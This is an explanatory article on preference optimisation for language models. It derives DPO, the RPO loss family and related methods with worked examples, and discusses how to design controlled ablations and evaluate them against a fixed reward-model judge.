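# Controlled ablations in language-model preference optimisation: objective, number of responses and reward source

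## What preference optimisation does and what can vary in it

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language-model training in which the model learns from judgements of which responses are better. Developers first train a network to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, which yields the SFT model). They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude all went through such a stage, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

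Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, describes it as a common observation that models trained only by imitation (SFT) do worse than models that also receive preference training, partly because preference training steers the model towards responses better than those in the example data.

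Researchers have published many methods for preference optimisation. A new method often changes the loss function, the number of responses per prompt and the source of the judgements all at once, and its inventors then compare its score with those of older methods. Researchers use controlled experiments to find out which of these changes produced the gain.

### From two answers to a loss

Suppose a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives two answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" Answer A explains that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises. Answer B is three friendly paragraphs about how bread simply dries out. A judge prefers A. SFT could train the model to imitate A but would not use B, whereas preference optimisation trains it on the contrast between the two.

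The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge's choice depends on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. With enough comparisons, a developer can fit an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores any response, by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

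The language model should then earn high reward without drifting too far from where it began. In the field's vocabulary the model in training is the policy, $\pi$, and the frozen model that anchors it is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The KL-regularised objective puts the two demands together:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

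The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. When developers maximise the reward model's score without a penalty, the text loses coherence, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics*. In comparisons of methods, the word "objective" on its own means the loss function that training minimises.

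This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so the whole expression is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Folding $r/\beta$ into the logarithm leaves the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a new distribution $\pi^*$, minus a term $\log Z(x)$ that does not depend on $\pi$:

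$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the SFT model gives A a probability of 40% and B 60%. If A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 1 and beta is 1, the formula multiplies 0.4 by $e^2$ and 0.6 by $e^1$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A rises to 64% and B falls to 36%. With a beta of 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the same rewards would take A above 99.9%. Only the ratio of reward to beta enters the formula, so the effect of a given beta depends on the scale of the rewards.

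Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that paper introduced, runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, the score that a trained model itself implies. In the bread example it comes to 0.48 for A and −0.52 for B. Those are not the original 2 and 1, but the gap is still exactly 1, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. That is a great convenience, since for a real model $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, averaged over all pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

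$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the first step the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the policy towards A and away from B, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as the method's main gain in simplicity and stability.

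Reinforcement learning searches for the same optimum by sampling answers and scoring them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples an answer from the current model and scores it with the reward model. A second trained network, the critic, is used to estimate how much better than expected each token was, and PPO limits the size of each update. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend for language models, has no critic. It samples several answers to a prompt, compares each one's score with the mean score of the others, and raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer accordingly.

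DPO and PPO can produce different models in practice even though they share an optimum in theory. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and a single comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever B has probability zero, so a policy that gives 10% to A and 90% to the third answer, which is absent from the data, minimises the loss. PPO could not produce this policy, because the reference policy in the example gives the third answer zero probability. The example is artificial in this respect, since Rafailov and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability. A milder version of the problem appeared in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response that the comparisons did not cover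 from 0.11 to 0.23. The learnt reward model made similar mistakes, but the KL penalty on freshly sampled responses limited their effect on PPO.

### The choices in a pipeline

The formulas don't specify most of a training run. An experimenter also has to choose a set of prompts and a starting model, including its pretrained network and the examples for its supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The responses may come from the SFT model, other models or people. N is the number of candidate responses sampled for each prompt, and K is the number used in the loss, so a pipeline that samples four answers and trains on the best and one other has N = 4 and K = 2. The reward source that judges the responses may be people, an AI judge, or a reward model trained on a finite set of choices made by either.

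The next choices are the objective and whether to train offline, on responses collected beforehand, or online, on responses sampled from the model as it changes. Tuning then sets beta, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. Finally, a person or an automated evaluator has to assess the result.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA start *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* from a similar list and ask which choices matter most. They use a family of losses, RPO, that lets an experimenter change one part at a time. Most published comparisons have lacked such a tool. Two well-known pipelines show how much methods can differ. Zephyr, a chat model that Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe in *Zephyr*, was trained with a typical DPO pipeline. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow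 instructions with human feedback*, is the standard example of a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

| Choice | Zephyr (DPO) | InstructGPT (reward model and PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on about 200,000 machine-generated dialogues | GPT-3 at three sizes, fine-tuned on human answers to about 13,000 prompts |
| Prompts | 64,000 from the public UltraFeedback dataset | 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, mostly from OpenAI's customers |
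| Writers of the responses | Four other chat models | OpenAI's own models, mostly SFT models; then the policy itself |
| N and K | N = 4, K = 2 (the best and a random other) | 4 to 9 ranked responses, all pairs in the reward model's loss; then fresh samples |
| Reward source | GPT-4's scores | About 40 contractors, through a learnt 6B reward model |
| Objective | DPO loss | PPO on the KL-penalised reward, with some pretraining updates mixed in |
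| Offline or online | Offline | Online |
| Tuning | Beta 0.1, batches of 32, three passes over the data | A per-token KL penalty and a separate weight for the pretraining updates |
| Evaluator | GPT-4, on two chat benchmarks | Human labellers, on prompts from customers outside the training data |

The pipelines differ on all nine lines, and the first line combines two differences. If one of the models scored higher on a common test, the loss could explain the result, but so could differences on any of the other eight lines, alone or in combination.

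Tunstall and colleagues published a comparison of this type, though with different competing models. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 6.86, and the 7B version of Xwin-LM, a PPO model, scored 6.19. Much of Zephyr's lead over Llama2-Chat may come from its base network rather than from the use of DPO instead of PPO, because Mistral-Instruct, a 7B model that the same paper classes as having supervised fine-tuning only, scored 6.84, almost the same as Llama2-Chat. The ranking also depends on the test. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, Llama2-Chat scored slightly higher than Zephyr, at 92.7% to 90.6%.

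### Ablation, confound and interaction

An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed. Each version tested is called an arm. Ahmadian and colleagues ran an ablation on clipping, PPO's cap on update size. They trained with and without clipping for both the policy and the critic. The reward curves hardly differed, because clipping had been active less than 5% of the time on average.

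A confound is a difference between two arms, other than the one under study, that could cause the result. The first comparison of DPO with PPO had several. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both arms began from the same SFT model, but PPO also trained on extra unlabelled prompts. The result is still fair evidence that DPO can compete with PPO. For dialogue, the team took a ready-made PPO model from an outside source but found no setting in which it beat the untrained base model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO instead, so the dialogue test provides very little evidence about PPO as a method.

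The choice of starting model can greatly change the results of preference optimisation. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train an SFT model, previously trained on general instructions, on a safety dataset, and 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. They then fine-tuned the SFT model further on safe responses from the same dataset and repeated DPO from there with the same loss, which raised the rate to 71.8%. If two methods were compared using these different starting models, the result would include this 16-point difference as well as any difference between the methods.

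Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other, and the same experiment may contain an example. The better starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1, so the gap between the methods shrank from 44 points to 28. However, PPO had started at 99.5% and had almost no room to rise, and a ceiling like this can look like an interaction between starting model and method. The separate helpfulness score showed little sign of an interaction, since the better starting model helped both methods about equally, by 2.6 for DPO and 2.8 for PPO.

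Ivison and colleagues came closer to a fair test by giving DPO and PPO the same 13B starting model and the same preference data. Across five datasets and eleven benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. The choice of preference dataset made a much larger difference. Average scores under DPO alone ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread more than ten times the gap between the methods, although the datasets differed in size as well as content. The 0.7-point gap cannot be attributed to the loss alone, because PPO also used a separate reward model and trained on fresh responses from its own policy, while DPO did neither.

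## A loss family whose parts can be changed one at a time

Ivison and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO changed the loss, the reward model and the origin of the responses together. Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) makes each of these a separate setting. Training aims to make the reward gap implied by the policy between responses match the gap computed from an explicit reward. The experimenter chooses how to measure the mismatch, where the explicit reward comes from, how many responses to compare, and whether to sample new ones or use stored ones. NVIDIA first used the loss in 2024 to train its Nemotron-4 340B model, with a single measure of mismatch and stored pairs of responses. Sun and colleagues extended it to the other settings.

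### A target for the gap

Take $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to the same prompt and write

$$a_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}, \qquad b_k = \eta\, r^\star(x, y_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the part of the implicit reward that a program can compute, $r^\star$ is the explicit reward, and eta ($\eta$) is a positive number that scales it. The full reward also contains $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is known as the partition function. As in DPO, this term cancels in the gap between two responses and leaves $a_1 - a_2$. The RPO loss for a pair compares this implicit gap with the target gap:

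$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\,a_1 - a_2 \,\big\|\, b_1 - b_2\,\big]$$

$\mathbb{D}$ is a distance that is zero when its two arguments are equal. DPO uses only which response is better, whereas RPO also uses how much better it is.

The loss is zero for every pair when $a_k$ and $b_k$ differ only by a constant for each prompt. Solving for the policy gives $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r^\star(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with $\eta/\beta$ in place of $1/\beta$. In the bread example, setting $\beta$ and $\eta$ to 1 raises answer A from 40% to 64%, as before. Increasing $\eta$ to 2 doubles the target gap and raises A to 83%.

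This minimum is the same for every distance, provided the targets are finite, so two arms with the same beta and eta but different distances have the same optimal policy. They can still produce different policies in practice, because training stops early, the network cannot fit every pair, and the data cover only some responses. An ablation of the distance measures how the two losses behave under these conditions.

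### Squares and backward KL

Sun and colleagues use two distances. Call the implicit gap $g$ and the target gap $t$. The squared distance is

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{sq}}[g \,\|\, t] = \tfrac{1}{2}(g - t)^2$$

The other distance first turns each gap into a probability with the logistic function. A target gap of 2 becomes an 88% chance that a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the first response. The backward Bernoulli KL divergence then compares the judge's probability with the policy's:

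$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}[g \,\|\, t] = \sigma(t)\log\frac{\sigma(t)}{\sigma(g)} + \big(1-\sigma(t)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(t)}{1-\sigma(g)}$$

Other authors would call this the forward divergence, since the target distribution comes first. The appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper also gives the same formula for the "forward" version, presumably by mistake, so anyone repeating the work should use the formula above and ignore the label.

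The gradient of each loss with respect to the implicit gap $g$ measures how strongly training changes that gap. The gradient is $g - t$ for the squared distance. For backward KL, only the terms containing $\sigma(g)$ depend on $g$, and their gradient is $\sigma(g) - \sigma(t)$. When the gradient is negative, training widens the gap in favour of the first response. The table covers the first step, where $g = 0$, and a pair further into training.

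| Implicit gap | Target gap | Backward KL | Squares | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.38 | −2 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 6 | −0.50 | −6 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.12 | −4 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |

Sun and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying a whole loss by a constant changes little. The relative sizes of the gradients from different pairs do matter. Under the squared loss, a pair with a target of 6 starts with a gradient three times as large as that of a pair with a target of 2. Under backward KL it is only 1.3 times as large, because no pair's gradient can exceed 1 in size. A few extreme rewards can therefore dominate a batch under the squared loss but not under backward KL.

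With a target of 6, backward KL gives almost the same gradient as DPO, whose target is infinite, until the implicit gap gets close to 6. By then both gradients are tiny, so the difference in targets has little effect.

Eta determines how many pairs are in this position. A reward gap of 0.6 with an eta of 10 gives a target of 6. Sun and colleagues searched eta from 1 to 100 for offline backward KL, and an eta of 100 gives the same target from a reward gap of only 0.06. A backward-KL arm with a large eta is therefore nearly the same as DPO. If the two score alike, as they roughly did in those experiments, the null result may mean only that the arms hardly differed. Publishing the selected eta and the distribution of target gaps would let readers judge this. If most targets exceed 5, the comparison is a weak test of whether reward sizes help.

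When the gaps $g$ and $t$ are both small, $\sigma(g) - \sigma(t)$ is close to $(g - t)/4$, a quarter of the squared-distance gradient. A backward-KL arm therefore behaves like the squared-distance loss when its targets are small and like DPO when they are large.

Under the squared distance, doubling eta has the same effect as halving beta, apart from a constant factor on the loss, so Sun and colleagues fix eta at 1 in those arms. The backward-KL arms therefore have one more setting to tune.

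### More than two responses

Extending the loss to $K$ responses by summing $(a_k - b_k)^2$ does not remove the partition function. Each true implicit reward contains the same unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$, which stays in the loss when there is no subtraction between responses.

The squared distance with leave-one-out solves this by comparing each response with the average of the others:

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{sqloo}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat a_k - \hat b_k\big)^2, \qquad \hat a_k = a_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} a_j$$

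with $\hat b_k$ defined in the same way. Adding a constant to every $a_k$ raises the average of the others by the same amount, so $\hat a_k$ stays as it was. For two responses the formula gives exactly twice the pairwise squared distance.

The categorical version of backward KL turns each list of rewards into a set of probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k^b \log\frac{q_k^b}{q_k^a}, \qquad q_k^a = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \quad q_k^b = \frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}}$$

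A constant $c$ added to every $a_k$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$ and cancels.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) had already derived essentially the same loss in a different way and called it InfoNCA. In that derivation, one of the $K$ responses comes from the ideal policy and the rest from the reference policy, and the task is to identify which one came from the ideal policy. The probability that it is response $k$ is exactly the softmax of the rewards. InfoNCA's temperature $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\eta$. InfoNCA uses the cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence, but the two differ by a term that does not depend on the policy, so their gradients are identical.

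For either distance, the gradient is a weighted sum over the responses, $\beta \sum_k S_k \nabla \log \pi(y_k \mid x)$. The weight is $S_k = q_k^a - q_k^b$ under categorical KL and $S_k = \frac{K}{K-1}(\hat a_k - \hat b_k)$ under leave-one-out squares. Training moves against the gradient, so the push on a response is $-S_k$. A positive push raises the response's probability.

Suppose a judge gives four answers the rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1 and the policy is still untrained, so every $a_k$ is zero. Under categorical KL the policy's four probabilities are 25% each, and with an eta of 1 the judge's are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The pushes are the differences:

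| Loss | Best answer (1) | Each middling answer (0) | Worst answer (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward KL, eta 0.1 | +0.026 | −0.001 | −0.024 |
| Backward KL, eta 1 | +0.28 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Backward KL, eta 10 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out squares, eta 1 | +1.78 | 0 | −1.78 |

The leave-one-out squares loss pushes the middling answers neither up nor down, because each one's reward equals the average of the other three. Backward KL pushes them down, because it raises an answer only if its exponentiated reward exceeds the group's average exponentiated reward. The middling answers' reward of 0 exponentiates to 1, but the average here is 1.27 because exponentiation gives high rewards more weight.

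A larger eta makes this stricter. At an eta of 10, the loss pushes the middling answers down as hard as the worst one, so the judge's distinction between them is lost. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for InfoNCA, where only the best response rises as alpha approaches zero. DPO produces a similar pattern when the best of these four answers is paired with a random other one. Averaged over the random choice, the push is +0.50 on the best answer and −0.17 on each of the rest, or two-thirds of the values in the bottom backward-KL row. An experiment on the number of responses that used a large eta would therefore begin with almost the same average update in its two-response and four-response arms.

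The softmax only loosely resembles the normalisation in GRPO, to which Sun and colleagues compare it. GRPO, a relative of RLOO, divides rewards by their spread within the group, which cancels any rescaling of the rewards, whereas the softmax weights in the table depend heavily on eta.

### Published methods as settings

DPO is the case where the target gap $t$ is infinite. Then $\sigma(t)$ is 1, the second term of the backward KL disappears, and the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(g)$, remains. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that each label is right with probability $c$, which amounts to a finite target of $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for every pair, or about 2.2 when $c$ is 90%.

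Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss with a constant target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the IPO loss as the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and $\frac{1}{2\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ corresponds to beta. Multiplying both the gap and the target by beta gives a target of ½ in units of implicit reward. This target is the same for every pair, whether the preferred answer won narrowly or easily.

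Distill DPO replaces the constant with a difference in reward-model scores. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train an explicit reward model, score the stored responses once in advance, and fit the implicit gap to the difference in scores by least squares. They want a finite target because of how DPO behaves with limited data. They show that when pairs share no responses and the policy has a free parameter for each response, every minimiser of the DPO loss drives the implicit gap to infinity, whatever the value of beta. Some of these minimisers give the preferred responses almost no probability. A larger beta slows convergence to such a policy but does not change the limit. These assumptions are extreme, although Fisch and colleagues point out that real datasets often have one label per pair and models have billions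 of parameters.

| Method | Distance | Target gap | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinite | Label only |
| cDPO | Backward KL | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for every pair | Label and an assumed error rate |
| IPO | Squares | ½ for every pair | Label only |
| Distill DPO | Squares | Gap in explicit reward | Reward model |
| BRAIn | Backward KL | Gap in explicit reward, with beta and eta at 1 | Reward model |
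| RLOO | Leave-one-out squares, on fresh samples | Gaps in explicit reward, with eta at 1 | Reward model |

Sun and colleagues also list DNO and SteerLM 2.0, which differ mainly in how they calculate the explicit reward. DNO uses a response's average chance of beating a response from the policy.

This layout shows which comparisons change only one part of the loss. DPO and Distill DPO differ in both the distance and the target, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. Backward-KL RPO with a moderate eta can be compared with either method, because it differs from DPO only in having finite targets that vary with the reward, and from Distill DPO only in the distance. IPO and Distill DPO both use a squared distance and differ only in the target.

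RLOO belongs to the family through its gradient. It scores each sampled answer by its reward minus a penalty for drift, $r^\star(x, y_k) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$, which equals $b_k - a_k$ when eta is 1. RLOO then subtracts the mean score of the other answers, which gives $\hat b_k - \hat a_k$. This is the push under leave-one-out squares, apart from the factor $\frac{K}{K-1}$. A program that samples fresh answers at each step, treats them as fixed data and descends the leave-one-out squares is therefore running RLOO. If it reads its answers from a file instead, it is doing offline regression, so an experimenter can switch between the two without changing the loss.

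Squared losses hold the policy near the reference policy by penalising the square of the log-ratio gap. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that the gradient of this penalty matches that of the KL divergence on responses sampled from the current policy, but generally not on stored responses. They illustrate the mismatch with a small example in which the squared penalty has minima far from the reference policy, where the KL divergence is not small. In their summarisation runs, the squared penalty and the KL divergence moved together when beta was large and the policy stayed close to its starting point, but not when beta was small. The same beta can therefore allow different amounts of drift in an online arm and an offline one.

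### Where the family ends

SimPO, a popular variant with no reference model, fits badly. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to win by a margin gamma:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_1|}\log\pi(y_1 \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_2|}\log\pi(y_2 \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens. Sun and colleagues place SimPO in the family only when gamma is zero. The other settings are backward KL, an infinite target and a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to length, though they concede that this policy is not a valid probability distribution. These settings cannot represent a positive gamma, because subtracting it from an infinite target leaves the target infinite.

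Even with gamma at zero, SimPO is not equivalent to using a reference whose log-probability is proportional to length. Using such a reference subtracts a multiple of the length from the policy's log-probability, whereas SimPO divides the log-probability by length. For example, a 10-token answer with a log-probability of −10 and a 20-token answer with −30 score −1 and −1.5 under SimPO (with beta at 1), so the shorter answer scores higher. Subtracting a reference of −2 per token gives both a score of 10. The reference that would reproduce SimPO exactly is $\pi(y \mid x)^{1 - 1/|y|}$. Its values add up to more than 1, so it is not a distribution, and it changes whenever the policy does, so it is not frozen. SimPO is better treated as a related method that changes the handling of length and the reference together.

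KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. Sun and colleagues test it but do not list it among the methods that the loss family recovers. Any comparison with KTO changes more than one of the family's settings.

PPO does not fit in the RPO family. RPO gives each response a single weight, $S_k$, and the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so every token gets the same weight. If an answer about stale bread has three correct sentences and one false one, training raises or lowers the probability of all four together. PPO's critic makes an estimate for each token, so PPO may lower the probability of the false sentence while raising that of the others. Sun and colleagues name this token-level credit as the missing link to PPO and leave a token-level RPO to later work. An experiment within the family can compare online with offline training, but its online arms represent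 RLOO and related methods, not PPO.

Cancelling the partition function also has the drawback that the loss depends only on the gap between implicit rewards, so rewards of 1 and −1 give the same loss as −3 and −5. With beta at 0.1, an implicit reward of −3 means that the log-probability of the preferred response has dropped by 30. Chen and colleagues suspect that this insensitivity to the level of the rewards is the main reason DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response during training. Their alternative, NCA, classifies each response separately as coming from the ideal policy or the reference policy. This constrains the level of the implicit reward, and in their runs it kept the preferred response from losing probability. NCA lies outside RPO because it is a pointwise loss.

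### Other ways to divide up the methods

Generalised preference optimisation (GPO), which Tang and colleagues introduced a year before Sun and colleagues' study, uses only labels. It minimises $f(g)$, where $f$ is a curve and $g$ is the implicit gap. A logistic curve gives DPO and a square gives IPO. A hinge, which is flat once the gap is wide enough, gives SLiC, an early offline method, without SLiC's supervised term. GPO covers more curves than RPO's two distances but has no input for the size of a reward gap, so it cannot be used to test whether that size is useful.

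GPO explains why comparing different losses at the same beta is unfair. Near the start of training, every smooth loss is approximately quadratic, and the strength of its pull towards the reference policy is $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ times beta. That ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO needs twice the beta of IPO for the same initial pull. The gap was wider in Tang and colleagues' runs, where the best beta was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most other losses. The meaning of beta also varies between versions of IPO. Tang and colleagues set the target for $g$ at 1 and Sun and colleagues set it at ½, so a beta of 0.1 sets a target log-ratio gap of 10 in the first paper and 5 in the second.

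*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) matches rewards one response at a time. It drops the partition function by taking $Z(x) = 1$ and fits $a_k$ directly to an explicit score, so it can learn from a thumbs-up on a single answer, which RPO cannot use because it needs a second response to subtract. But $Z(x) = 1$ rarely holds for an arbitrary reward. In the bread example with beta at 1, an implicit reward of 2 for answer A would require a probability of $0.4e^2$, or 296%. Rescaling the two scores to 1 and 0 still requires 109%. The paper's appendix derives the prompt-dependent term that the general case needs. Wang and colleagues also put implicit and explicit rewards on a common scale before comparing them, and this scaling is another choice that can differ between arms.

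UNA's experiments also show that a unified loss is not enough to make a comparison controlled. The arm trained on scores beat DPO on most benchmarks, but it had a different loss, richer feedback and a learning rate six times as high. In both UNA and RPO, the log-ratio becomes very large when the reference policy gives a good response almost no probability. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this problem for UNA. Sampling the responses from the SFT model, as Sun and colleagues do, largely avoids it, but using responses written by other models may not.

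Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, break the variants of DPO into seven components: length normalisation, the curve (which they call the link function), the margin, the reference policy, a weight that depends on the prompt, rejection sampling of the data, and an added supervised loss. Because length normalisation is a separate component, RainbowPO is the better framework for studying SimPO. Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the loss of ORPO, a method that merges supervised and preference training, and found that it contains a form of length normalisation, which ORPO's inventors did not highlight and which is usually associated with SimPO.

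*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) takes a more abstract view and treats PPO, DPO and IPO as cases of a general objective called ΨPO. The framework can include PPO because it classifies methods by what they optimise and how they regularise it. It is less useful for an ablation, because moving from PPO to DPO changes the loss, the data and the regularisation at once.

These frameworks sometimes differ on what counts as one change. For example, SimPO's margin fits poorly into RPO. Zhao and colleagues first tried it as a margin in ordinary DPO, where performance fell steadily as the margin increased. They then reinterpreted it as a hypothetical reference policy that favours the preferred response in every pair by a fixed amount per token. This let them blend it with the SFT model through a single mixing weight, with SimPO at one end and length-normalised DPO at the other. "Removing the margin"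 therefore changes the margin in one framework and the reference policy in another, so an ablation report should give the full loss of each arm as well as name the part that changed.

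## Testing against a judge that is known in advance

Writing out the full loss of each arm shows how the arms differ, but the experimenter still has to measure which did better. Researchers usually train on one public dataset and score the resulting models on an unrelated benchmark. Sun and colleagues doubt that this works. They ask, for example, whether training on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, has to improve a model's MT-Bench score at all.

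Suppose the people who labelled the training data preferred short, cautious answers, while the model that grades the benchmark gives higher scores to long, detailed ones. A model trained with loss A fits the labels closely, so its answers become short and cautious. A model trained with loss B fits them poorly and stays close to the SFT model, whose answers are longer. The benchmark ranks B first, although A is better at learning preferences. If an experimenter then tunes beta for A by benchmark score, they will choose a higher value, which keeps the model closer to the SFT model and makes it fit the labels less well.

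Sun and colleagues describe model alignment as a chain of steps. Developers replace an ideal goal, such as a helpful and honest model, with a formal goal, such as their annotators' preferences. They then train models towards the formal goal and evaluate them on benchmarks. Preference optimisation is only the step from the formal goal to the models. A known judge lets researchers measure that step alone, because the same reward model labels the training data and scores the finished models. A difference in reward between two arms therefore cannot come from a mismatch between the annotators' preferences and the benchmark's criteria.

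### The set-up step by step

The judge is Nemotron-4-340B-RM, an NVIDIA reward model that was then among the leaders on the RewardBench benchmark. Sun and colleagues define its preferences as the ground truth, so they think any reasonable reward model would work as the judge.

They then make the starting models by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a chat model from the same family as the judge. The prompts come from lmsys-1M, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. All arms of a given size start from the same fine-tuned model.

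The preference data use another 120,000 lmsys-1M prompts, none of which appear in the fine-tuning set. The SFT model samples several answers to each prompt and the judge scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response and a random one the rejected response. Sun and colleagues do not state how many answers they sampled. Offline arms train on this dataset, while online arms query the judge directly, except for a few that use a reward model learnt from the stored preferences. Those few barely improved on the SFT model.

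The paper evaluates the models on three sets of prompts. It uses 1,024 lmsys validation prompts to choose hyperparameters and the best checkpoint, another 1,024 lmsys prompts as the test set, and 805 AlpacaEval prompts to test the models on a different distribution. The judge scores each model's answers, and the paper reports the average reward and the win rate over the SFT model. The 8B results are averages of three runs with a 95% confidence interval, while the 70B models have one run each.

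Separate test prompts matter because the best validation score is partly luck. An offline run takes about 470 steps and saves a checkpoint every 50, giving nine candidates. A 70B online run saves one every 10 steps for up to 250 steps, giving up to 25. The highest of 25 noisy scores is likely to be more inflated than the highest of nine, but this inflation does not carry over to new prompts.

Average reward and win rate also complement each other. The 8B SFT model has an average reward of 5.28 on the test prompts, and the DPO model has 5.50. The reward has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of 0.22 is large. The win rate of 70.5% is easier to interpret, although it ignores the size of each win.

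### User prompts against synthetic prompts

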